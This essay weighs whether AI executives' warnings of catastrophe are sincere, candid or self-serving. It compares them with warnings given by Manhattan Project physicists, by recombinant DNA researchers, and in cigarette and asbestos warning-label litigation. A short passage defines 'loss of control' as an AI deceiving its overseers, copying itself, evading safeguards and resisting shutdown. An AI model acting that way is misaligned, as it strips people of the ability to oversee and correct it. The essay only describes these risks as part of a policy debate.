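# Warning of AI catastrophe while building frontier AI: candor or self-service?

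## What AI executives have warned of and what critics say the warnings are for

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Only a few companies build such models, and leaders of four of them have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic for humanity: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Elon Musk of xAI, which makes Grok. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*.

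In September 2026, within days of an Anthropic researcher's resignation in protest, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower AI development. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked why three multibillionaires would agree that their own companies' technologies might be too dangerous. In October Hassabis described recent hacking by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as "early warning shots". He thought the incidents were minor only because the systems were still fairly weak, and that similar incidents could become major within a couple of years (*Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, The News International, 2026). The companies kept building AI, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and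 undesirable".

### What the word "catastrophe" covers

Executives who warn of catastrophe can mean quite different events. "Doom" is a catch-all, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It covers misuse, where someone uses a capable model to design a biological weapon, attack computer networks or cripple infrastructure. It also covers loss of control, where the system itself deceives its overseers, copies itself, evades safeguards and resists shutdown. That danger grows if AI starts improving AI faster than anyone can follow. Either could lead to extinction at worst, but many warnings stop short of that. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) begins by listing the risks as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has used "existential risk" for an event that harms or kills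 very many people, which is well short of extinction.

Two executives can sound equally alarmed and want opposite policies, depending on which danger they fear. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that people who mainly fear misuse tend to want to race China to the most powerful systems, while people who mainly fear loss of control tend to want to shut the work down.

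The numbers are just as loose. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which may or may not mean human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Musk has gone as high as 20 percent, and Amodei's figure of 25 percent is for things going "really, really badly", so the three numbers do not all measure the same event. Inside a laboratory, Axios explained, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. To outsiders it sounds like a failure rate, as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster and that Boeing did not yet know how to make it safe.

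### Truth, belief and benefit

The public argument runs together three questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whom it benefits.

Suppose a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation tells a patient that one person in fifty dies of this one. Hospital records can show whether the figure is right. The surgeon may believe it, or he may privately think it far too high and give it because the hospital's lawyers want him to. Either way, the warning can help him, because the patient trusts him more and a signed form makes a lawsuit harder to win. The figure can be right, and he can be honest about it, while he still has a financial interest in the operation. He could also believe everything he says and still leave out what the patient most needs to know, that physiotherapy works about as well.

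Sincerity here means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. Candor means doing so without leaving out or softening anything the audience needs to know. A surgeon who believes what he says but forgets to mention physiotherapy is sincere but not candid. Self-service means using a warning to gain sales, favorable rules or freedom from blame, whether or not the speaker believes it. A speaker can therefore be sincere and self-serving at the same time.

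Several of the harsher critics distinguish whether the warnings are sincere from whether they are true or serve the industry. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks the extinction scenario confuses a way of describing language models with how they work. He argues that a model has no goals of its own, only regularities in its output that researchers find it useful to describe as goals, and that these regularities cannot generate further goals such as self-preservation. He still accepts that the researchers give these warnings in good faith. A law professor writing in Undark about the 2023 statement judged most of its signers "genuinely concerned", but added that a public fixation on extinction would benefit industry insiders.

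The public is divided along similar lines. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico in mid-September 2026. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26 percent took the warnings for marketing. About 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. On those figures, at least roughly one in eight respondents saw such a risk but did not say that the leaders believe their own warnings. Those views are consistent, because an executive's motives are poor evidence about the danger itself. To judge the danger, Lovely mentions the option of listening to people who know the technology and have no stake in it, such as the researcher Yoshua Bengio.

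### The candor view and three charges

On the candor view, the people who see the technology first are telling everyone else what worries them. Axios pointed out in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the large laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept informing the public about the risks even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to protect themselves from rivals or stricter control.

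Lovely also argues that if talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the other technology giants would be using it too. In late 2024 most of them dismissed the danger, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Zuckerberg had tried in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, by one account because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do the world harm. This seems a strong reply to the idea that the whole industry profits from fear. It is weaker against the narrower suspicion that warnings help companies whose reputations rest on caution, because those companies need the public to think that caution matters, while a company that sells chips to everyone has no need to look like the most careful builder.

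Critics who see the warnings as marketing say that warning of extinction also advertises AI's power. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that only a hugely consequential technology could justify the enormous sums going into AI, and that nothing looks more consequential than one that could end civilization. He jokes that such a technology could also handle your work email. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term the Virginia Tech scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Showing that an executive is sincere doesn't rebut Serazio's argument, because he says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

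Dave Karpf (2026) makes the charge of regulatory positioning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Amodei has consistently asked for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, above all rules that would require every company to adopt the testing and auditing Anthropic already does. A firm that asks for such rules gets credit for public spirit while its rivals pay to catch up. Karpf's evidence isn't decisive, because a company that sincerely thought a safety practice necessary would also adopt it and then ask the government to require it of everyone. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, existential risk is a convenient subject for an industry facing mass opposition to its data centers and bans on AI in classrooms, because it draws attention away from harms already under way.

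Moral cover means using a warning to appear or feel less blameworthy for going ahead. Seymour comes closest to making this charge when he asks why people would build something to which they give a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. "The risk is the justification", he answers: if conscientious people do not build it with proper constraints, somebody worse will. At its strongest, the objection is that this reasoning treats any increase in danger as more reason for careful people to continue, so no level of danger could be a reason to stop. Amodei denies that he reasons this way. He holds that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, that good choices can make it very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible.

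### Where the charges pull against each other

Critics often make all three charges at once, though the charges do not fit together easily. Marketing works only if the audience is impressed and keeps buying. Regulatory positioning requires lawmakers to be worried enough to legislate, but only in ways the company prefers, and frightened people do not reliably limit themselves to those measures. If the warnings are a sales campaign, they also have a serious chance of getting the product restricted. In the September poll, 48 percent wanted AI development paused, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Members of Congress from both parties responded to that month's warnings by discussing guardrails and new regulation, and one senator had already proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios reported that the laboratories feared losing control of the politics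 altogether. Months earlier, several AI chief executives had privately said they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*.

A critic can partly answer this by arguing that the warnings affect audiences differently. Talk of danger reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with investors and large business customers even while it puts off consumers and voters. That reply is reasonable, but it turns a general accusation into one about a particular warning and the people who heard it. The charge that warnings provide moral cover is also hard to reconcile with the most cynical version of the marketing charge, because someone who thinks the danger is invented may want to look less blameworthy but has nothing to feel guilty about.

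Almost anything an AI executive says invites suspicion. Executives who promise a transformed future are told that today's products are underwhelming, and those who warn of catastrophe while spending heavily to bring the technology closer are accused of hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. An accusation that would follow any statement tells us little about the one actually made, so evidence of an executive's motives has to come from something other than the wording of the warning.

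### Four checks

Four checks can supply some of that evidence. They can help readers judge whether a speaker is sincere, whether he is candid and whether the warning serves him, but not whether the warning is true.

One way to test executives' sincerity is to compare their private statements with their public ones. An executive who warns in public but scoffs in private is insincere, while one who is more frightened in private than in public is sincere but not fully candid, since he has softened what the audience needs to know. The testimony so far points more to the second case. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely, after very private conversations with nearly everyone relevant, that the concern was usually genuine. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the researcher who resigned in September 2026 wrote that executives "couch their phrasing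 in the press" while expressing fear privately. Both are insiders reporting what colleagues told them. Letters and emails their writers never expected to become public would be stronger evidence.

Another way to judge sincerity is to ask what the speaker lost and gained by giving the warning. People seldom give up something valuable to say what they don't believe, so a warning that loses customers or money is some evidence of sincerity. Gains are harder to interpret. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 while Amodei was arguing that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do. Investors may have been persuaded by that argument, or they may simply have valued the company's products. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.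 That would be good evidence if outsiders could measure what the company gave up and compare it with what its reputation for caution brought in.

A speaker's requests often reveal more about his sincerity than how alarmed he sounds. A request for a specific rule that would soon bind his own company, at some expense, is hard to explain as positioning, whereas a request for regulation in general commits the company to nothing. Hassabis's proposals in October 2026 fall somewhere between. He said that the world would eventually need an international framework, and asked for a certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can change quickly with the technology. A sincere person could well want that, but so could a company that wants the rules to stay flexible.

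The last check is what the speaker did after giving the warning. Karpf applies it when he remarks that Amodei, Anthropic's chief, is "not worried enough to delay going public". Continuing to build is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears, because the executives have given reasons for it in advance. The inevitability argument is that others will build the technology whatever the speaker does, so abstaining changes nothing. The responsible-builder argument is that the world is safer if a particular cautious developer is among those building it. Someone who sincerely accepts either argument will keep building, but so will someone who only wants the money. Better evidence would be an act that only the sincere person would be likely to choose, such as holding back a finished product while a rival releases one, or keeping a safety promise after it has become expensive. Amodei's statement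 that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI describes the largest act of this kind, but outsiders can hold the company to it only if they know in advance which findings would count as losing that faith.

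## Physicists and biologists who warned about their own work

There is private evidence that the physicists who built the atomic bomb were sincere in their warnings. Several members of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the bomb, described their fears in secret documents for their own government. They were writing to persuade officials, not just for themselves, but they had no product to sell and no voters to impress.

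### Secret warnings about the bomb

The earliest warning came with a request for government support. In the summer of 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Franklin Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that recent work on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that one carried by boat into a port might destroy the whole port. He pointed to signs of German interest in uranium and asked the administration to keep in touch with the physicists and help speed up their experiments. Szilard drafted the letter, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In response, Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for the physicists' research.

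Szilard's later conduct counts against the cynical view that he, a nuclear researcher himself, gave the most frightening account of uranium because it was also the best argument for funding the research. He and Einstein said they urged the work because Germany might build a bomb first. If they meant it, their positions should have changed once that reason no longer held, and both did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* records that Einstein later said he would have "never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail.

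Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the bomb continued. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the weapon, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist James Franck then formed a committee at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago to study the question. Szilard was one of its seven members.

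In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They argued that secrecy could not prevent it, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. A larger American arsenal would not keep the country safe either, they argued, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years later.

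Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking an international agreement to control such weapons. If agreement looked unlikely, they argued, the United States should put off even the demonstration to delay the arms race and lengthen its lead. That plan depended on ample support for further development, so although they asked the government not to use the bomb without warning, they did not ask it to stop the research.

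Franck and colleagues also addressed why scientists who had started this work were now reluctant to see it used. They said they had feared a German bomb in the hands of a government without scruples. A military censor later blacked out the next sentence. Elsewhere they wrote that if the government first demonstrated the bomb and then consulted opinion at home and abroad, other nations might "assume a share of the responsibility" for using it. This proposal went further than a warning because it would share the decision as well as the blame, though a suspicious reader could take it as a search for moral cover.

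Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. Four physicists on a scientific panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was developed, advised that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. In the first draft of his petition, which Mitchell quotes in *The First Nuclear Protest*, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. He sent copies to colleagues at other project sites with a covering letter. In the letter, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that the project's scientists would have far less excuse for silence (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

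The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (July 17, 1945), was milder. Szilard and 69 co-signers accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight, but asked Truman not to order one unless the United States had published detailed peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibility of setting a precedent. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

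Signing carried some risk. The FBI was already following Szilard, and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, was seeking advice on how to combat him and his colleagues. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, found two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven. After the war Szilard campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and in 1949 he published a short story imagining his own trial as a war criminal.

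These scientists were more candid with their government than they could be with anyone else, because the Espionage Act barred them from showing the Franck Report to outsiders. The public could not read it until 1946, and even then passages were missing. So neither the people of Hiroshima nor American taxpayers had information about the danger that they could understand and act on. The officials who enforced the secrecy bear most of the blame, but the scientists had accepted secrecy as a condition of the work.

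### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, went further than signing a petition by asking to leave the bomb project. He had at first put the idea of a bomb out of his mind. In an essay quoted by The Independent, he later wrote that he feared someone would build one, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". Fear of a German bomb changed his mind. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked to leave near the end of that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own project.

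Security officers at Los Alamos had a thick file portraying Joseph Rotblat as a Soviet spy. He showed that the incriminating conversations in it were invented, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. (She died in the Holocaust.) He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. His departure is very strong evidence of sincerity, because he gave up a place on the most exciting project in physics and had a file opened on him as a suspected spy. But it achieved nothing as a warning at the time, because his colleagues weren't allowed to know why he had left.

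Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right and would join the debate after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by shortening the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought that these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most of the others were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

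After leaving the Manhattan Project, Joseph Rotblat moved into medical physics, helped organize a traveling exhibition on the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, half a century after he left the project, so it would be odd to count the prize as a motive. He did not claim to be a better man than his colleagues, and forty years after leaving he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

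### "Known sin" and the claim of credit

Oppenheimer made the most famous confession, and he recommended his profession in the same lecture. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1947, he said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". Technology Review later printed the lecture, and Time's *Science* reported this passage and what followed it. Oppenheimer expected science to produce more instruments of destruction, and also better health and easier work. He did not want scientists to stop, and he thought that their way of life, with its freedom from authority and readiness to admit mistakes, might even have something to offer everyone else.

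An often-quoted reply to Oppenheimer supposedly came from John von Neumann, the mathematician who had worked on the bomb with him. Thorpe (2023), in *The author of 'Oppenheimer'*, gives it as "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Another version is that sometimes someone confesses a sin to take credit for it.

The attribution is plausible but not firm, so the jibe should carry a "reportedly". Thorpe, a sociologist who wrote a book on Oppenheimer, offers no letter, date or witness for it in this essay. He quotes it after observing that Oppenheimer sometimes seemed to encourage the idea that the bomb was his personal creation, and does not present it as an answer to the "known sin" lecture. Von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam gives some indirect support in the Nuclear Museum's *Stanislaus Ulam’s Interview (1979)*, where he recalls that von Neumann did not especially like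 Oppenheimer. But he adds that von Neumann testified fairly at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance.

Whoever said it, the remark is an early version of the self-service charge. It could be true even if Oppenheimer's remorse was sincere, because a man can feel guilty and still enjoy what his guilt implies about his importance. Thorpe notes that the bomb was the product of a huge scientific, industrial and military operation and had no individual father. The historian Barton Bernstein (2007), in *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb*, observes that Oppenheimer often claimed not to want the title of father of the bomb, yet was frequently proud of his major role in creating it. Oppenheimer came close to conceding some of this himself. According to the history-of-science magazine Distillations, he explained in 1965 that the sin he meant was the pride of scientists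 who thought they knew what was good for man.

Oppenheimer's conduct is mixed evidence of whether his confession was sincere. He worked for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and in 1949 he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which contributed to his political downfall. If he had only wanted credit, he would have had easier ways to get it. But he also defended the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the rest of his life, on the ground that they had saved lives, and it is hard to say how much his confession meant if he still thought the act was justified.

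Ulam made a blunter accusation against Teller, who pressed for the hydrogen bomb. He suggested, though he said he had no proof, that Teller felt pointing out the dangers would win more support for his own ideas and might bring him more influence. This accusation is closer than von Neumann's joke to what critics now say of AI companies, because the suspected reward is money and authority for the next project.

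### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When colleagues objected that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, he postponed the experiment.

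In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues made the concern public in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal Science. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. They urged researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this work, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

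The letter was candid. Its signers admitted that they were judging potential risks with little experimental evidence, and that waiting would mean postponing or abandoning worthwhile research. They also named the experiments they wanted paused, so other scientists could tell whether anyone was breaking the pause. Researchers appear to have kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the experiments. Lawyers told them they might be sued if someone caught an infection from their laboratories. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg and four other organizers, matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

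| Containment | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms, with no sign of greater danger than the original | Restricted entry, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure that keeps microbes inside the room |
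| High | Possibly severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The participants added a second barrier, which they called biological containment, by requiring bacteria and carrier DNA that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from the most dangerous microbes, but scientists could resume the rest under the new precautions. The NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and loosened them from the end of the decade, as experience failed to show the harm people had feared.

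### Who made the rules

Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. The people who wanted to do the experiments had decided what safety precautions were needed, while laboratory technicians and neighbors, who would share the risk, had almost no say. The organizers of the Asilomar conference had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the agency's guidelines, but private companies did so only voluntarily.

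Defenders reply that no law or accident had forced the biologists to stop. Berg (2008), in *Meetings That Changed the World*, argued that the scientists won public trust because those who raised the alarm had every incentive to continue the work. He counted avoiding restrictive legislation as a success, which is what the critics complained of.

The reply is most convincing about the warning, and the criticism about the rules that followed, so I would not treat them as competing accounts of the same act.

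The signers paused promising work before anyone had been hurt, which is good evidence that they meant what they wrote. It does not show that they were the right people to decide when to resume. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied them. The board let the work proceed with extra safeguards, so laypeople could evidently take part in such a decision without ending the research.

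Some of those who warned about the technology also profited from it. Two signers of the 1974 letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed a basic method for recombining DNA. Their universities applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and eventually earned about $255 million from licenses. In 1976, two years after signing the letter, Boyer became a co-founder and part-owner of Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs with the technique. This doesn't show that either man signed for gain, since calling for a pause was an odd way to promote a method that few people outside biology had heard of.

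### Employees and owners

The biologists could pause because they controlled their own experiments, a fairly small group of laboratories had the necessary skills, and a delay of several months did them little harm. The physicists had none of these advantages. The government owned the bomb, and if a physicist stopped work, a colleague took over his task. Szilard stayed and argued, while Rotblat left and had to keep quiet about it. Neither man could have halted the project, and neither stood to make a fortune if it succeeded.

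That limits how much their example can excuse the head of a company. An employee who warns and stays may have little influence beyond the warning. An owner or chief executive can delay or cancel a product, and may profit if he does neither. He also answers to investors, which makes a voluntary pause harder for him than it was for Berg. This applies to the AI executives who called for slower development in September 2026. Berg saw the difficulty in his own field and advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.

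## Cigarette and asbestos warnings as a defence against blame

Unlike Szilard and Rotblat, a company that sells a dangerous product has a financial reason to warn people, because the warning can determine who pays when someone gets hurt. American sellers must generally tell users about dangers they know or should know about, and an adequate warning meets that duty. The seller can then argue that an injured person misused the product, if he read the instructions and ignored them, or that he accepted the danger, if he understood it and went ahead anyway. A legislature can protect sellers further by fixing the wording of a label and forbidding courts to demand more.

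### Knowing a danger and accepting it

Assumption of risk is the legal rule that a person who knows about a danger and voluntarily accepts it may lose the right to compensation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the traditional rule in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos case decided under Texas law. For the defense to apply, the injured person had to know the facts that made the situation dangerous, know that it was dangerous, appreciate how serious the danger was, and expose himself to it voluntarily. He had to actually understand the danger himself, and it was not enough that a sensible person in his place would have understood it.

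In some lawsuits over defective products, the seller also had to show that the choice to take the risk was unreasonable. One man kept driving his new car after a mechanic told him that its faulty steering and suspension would kill him, and then crashed. He still won against the manufacturer, and the appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury was entitled to ask whether he had really chosen the risk or his circumstances had forced it on him. But a woman who read and understood the instructions for a home hair-waving kit, and then disregarded several of them, lost her case.

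A clear warning therefore helps a seller prove that the injured person knew about the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that the person was free to avoid it.

### The cigarette label

In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health spokesman, concluded that smoking was dangerous enough to require action. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, then adopted a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Before the commission enforced the rule, Congress passed a law in July 1965 that required a milder warning on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law also barred regulators from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labeled cigarettes.

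Congress strengthened the label in 1969, changing "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous", and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. For cigarettes that carried the label, the same law barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on advertising or promotion based on smoking and health. The companies had to print the warning, but they could argue that the law protected them from lawsuits for failing to give a better one.

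They made that argument against Rose Cipollone, who started smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The companies contended that the labeling laws protected them from liability for anything they did after 1965, and the lower courts largely agreed. For the earlier years, the jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers and had broken promises about health that it made in its advertising. But it also found that Cipollone had "voluntarily and unreasonably encountered a known danger" and assigned her 80 percent of the responsibility. Her estate received nothing, and her husband was to receive $400,000 for his own losses from the broken promises.

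The Supreme Court decided the case as Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992) and cut back the companies' protection. It held that the 1965 law blocked no lawsuits for damages and that the 1969 law blocked only some.

| What the smoker's family alleged | Could the claim go ahead under the 1969 law? |
|---|---|
| Advertisements or promotions should have carried more or clearer warnings | No |
| Advertising undercut the required label | No |
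| The companies were careless in their testing or research | Yes |
| The companies broke specific promises about health | Yes |
| The companies lied about important facts | Yes |
| The companies hid important facts | Yes, if they had a duty to disclose them by means other than advertising |
| The companies conspired to deceive the public | Yes |
| The companies failed to use a safer design | Yes, as they conceded |

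Only four of the nine justices joined this reading of the 1969 law. Three others would have let all the claims proceed, and two would have blocked more. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, distinguished a duty to warn about smoking, which Congress had partly displaced, from the general duty not to deceive. Congress had shown no sign of wanting to excuse fraud. The Court followed the same reasoning in Altria v. Good (2008), when it allowed smokers to sue for fraud over the tar and nicotine in "light" cigarettes.

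### "Everyone knew"

A company can use a smoker's knowledge against her even if she learned of the danger from somebody else. In the Cipollone trial, defense lawyers proposed telling the jury that a manufacturer has no duty to warn people about a danger they already know about. To support such arguments, cigarette companies hired historians to testify about what the public had known.

Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford, documented the practice in a Lancet article that History News Network reprinted as *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?* He counted at least 29 historians who had testified for the industry. Most often they said that everyone had always known cigarettes were dangerous, which Proctor calls "common knowledge", and that even after 1964 there was room for responsible disagreement with the Surgeon General, which he calls "open controversy". The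 first claim implied that smokers had only themselves to blame, and the second that the companies had acted properly in denying the danger. Proctor discloses in *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006) that he has testified for people suing the industry, so he is not neutral, but both arguments are easy to find in the historians' sworn testimony.

The industry's claim that the evidence was uncertain is hard to reconcile with its claim that smokers knew the risk. If a company with its own scientists could honestly deny the danger, an ordinary smoker could hardly have known enough to accept it. Some of the industry's historians replied that the public can believe something before scientists have proved it. That is true, and many smokers surely suspected that cigarettes were bad for them. But assumption of risk traditionally requires a person to appreciate how serious the danger is, and a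 vague suspicion is not enough. Proctor asks whether 12- and 13-year-olds who were just starting to smoke knew about emphysema, and how many people even today know that smoking can cause blindness or bladder cancer.

The companies also worked to keep smokers uncertain. Researchers published the first solid evidence of the danger in 1950, and the industry began trying to discredit it almost immediately, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. In 1969, the year Congress strengthened the label, an internal document at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson included the line "doubt is our product". In 2006, a judge in the federal government's civil case against the major companies found that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. The Cipollone jury had earlier rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims put to it.

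By the 2010s, tobacco companies had stopped disputing that cigarettes were harmful. KFF Health News' *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court* describes their favorite defense as the argument that nearly everyone knew this. The argument also succeeded in South Korea, where the Supreme Court found no defect in cigarette warnings because decades of news reports had made the risks widely known. A commentary on the ruling, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, objects that long-term smokers often start as children, and that by the time they learn more, addiction has limited their freedom to choose.

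### Whether asbestos workers received a real warning

Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. After a day's work he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed that it dissolved in the lungs. In 1964 a doctor who saw cloudy patches on his X-rays advised him to avoid asbestos dust as much as he could. Five years later doctors diagnosed asbestosis, irreversible scarring of the lungs, and in 1970 they also found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Borel testified, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it", but he died before his case came to trial.

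The manufacturers argued both that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968 and that the danger was obvious. One of their own expert witnesses weakened the first claim by agreeing that asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s. In any case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and expected them to test their products, which none of these companies had done. The second claim was hard to reconcile with the companies' silence or with Borel's testimony about what insulators believed.

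Three of the six manufacturers never gave a warning. Johns-Manville put one on its packages in 1964, and Fibreboard and Ruberoid followed in 1966 with nearly the same wording. The 1964 label read in part: "Inhalation of asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful". It told workers to avoid breathing the dust and to wear respirators where they could not get enough ventilation.

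These labels became the main issue when the companies asked the court to reconsider its ruling against them. Judge John Minor Wisdom answered that the labels gave no idea how serious the risk was, since they mentioned neither cancer nor death. He called the advice to avoid breathing the dust "black humor", because insulation workers had no way to avoid it. Borel had never worked anywhere with adequate ventilation and had found he could not breathe in a respirator. The labels also came too late for him, because his disease was irreversible by the mid-1960s. Some of the labels might have alerted the contractors who bought the insulation, but Wisdom held that a warning must be reasonably likely to reach the workers who use the product.

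The jury thought that Borel had been careless about his own safety. He won anyway, because failing to discover or guard against a defect is different from knowingly accepting it. His widow was awarded $79,436 in damages, part of which other manufacturers had already paid in settlements.

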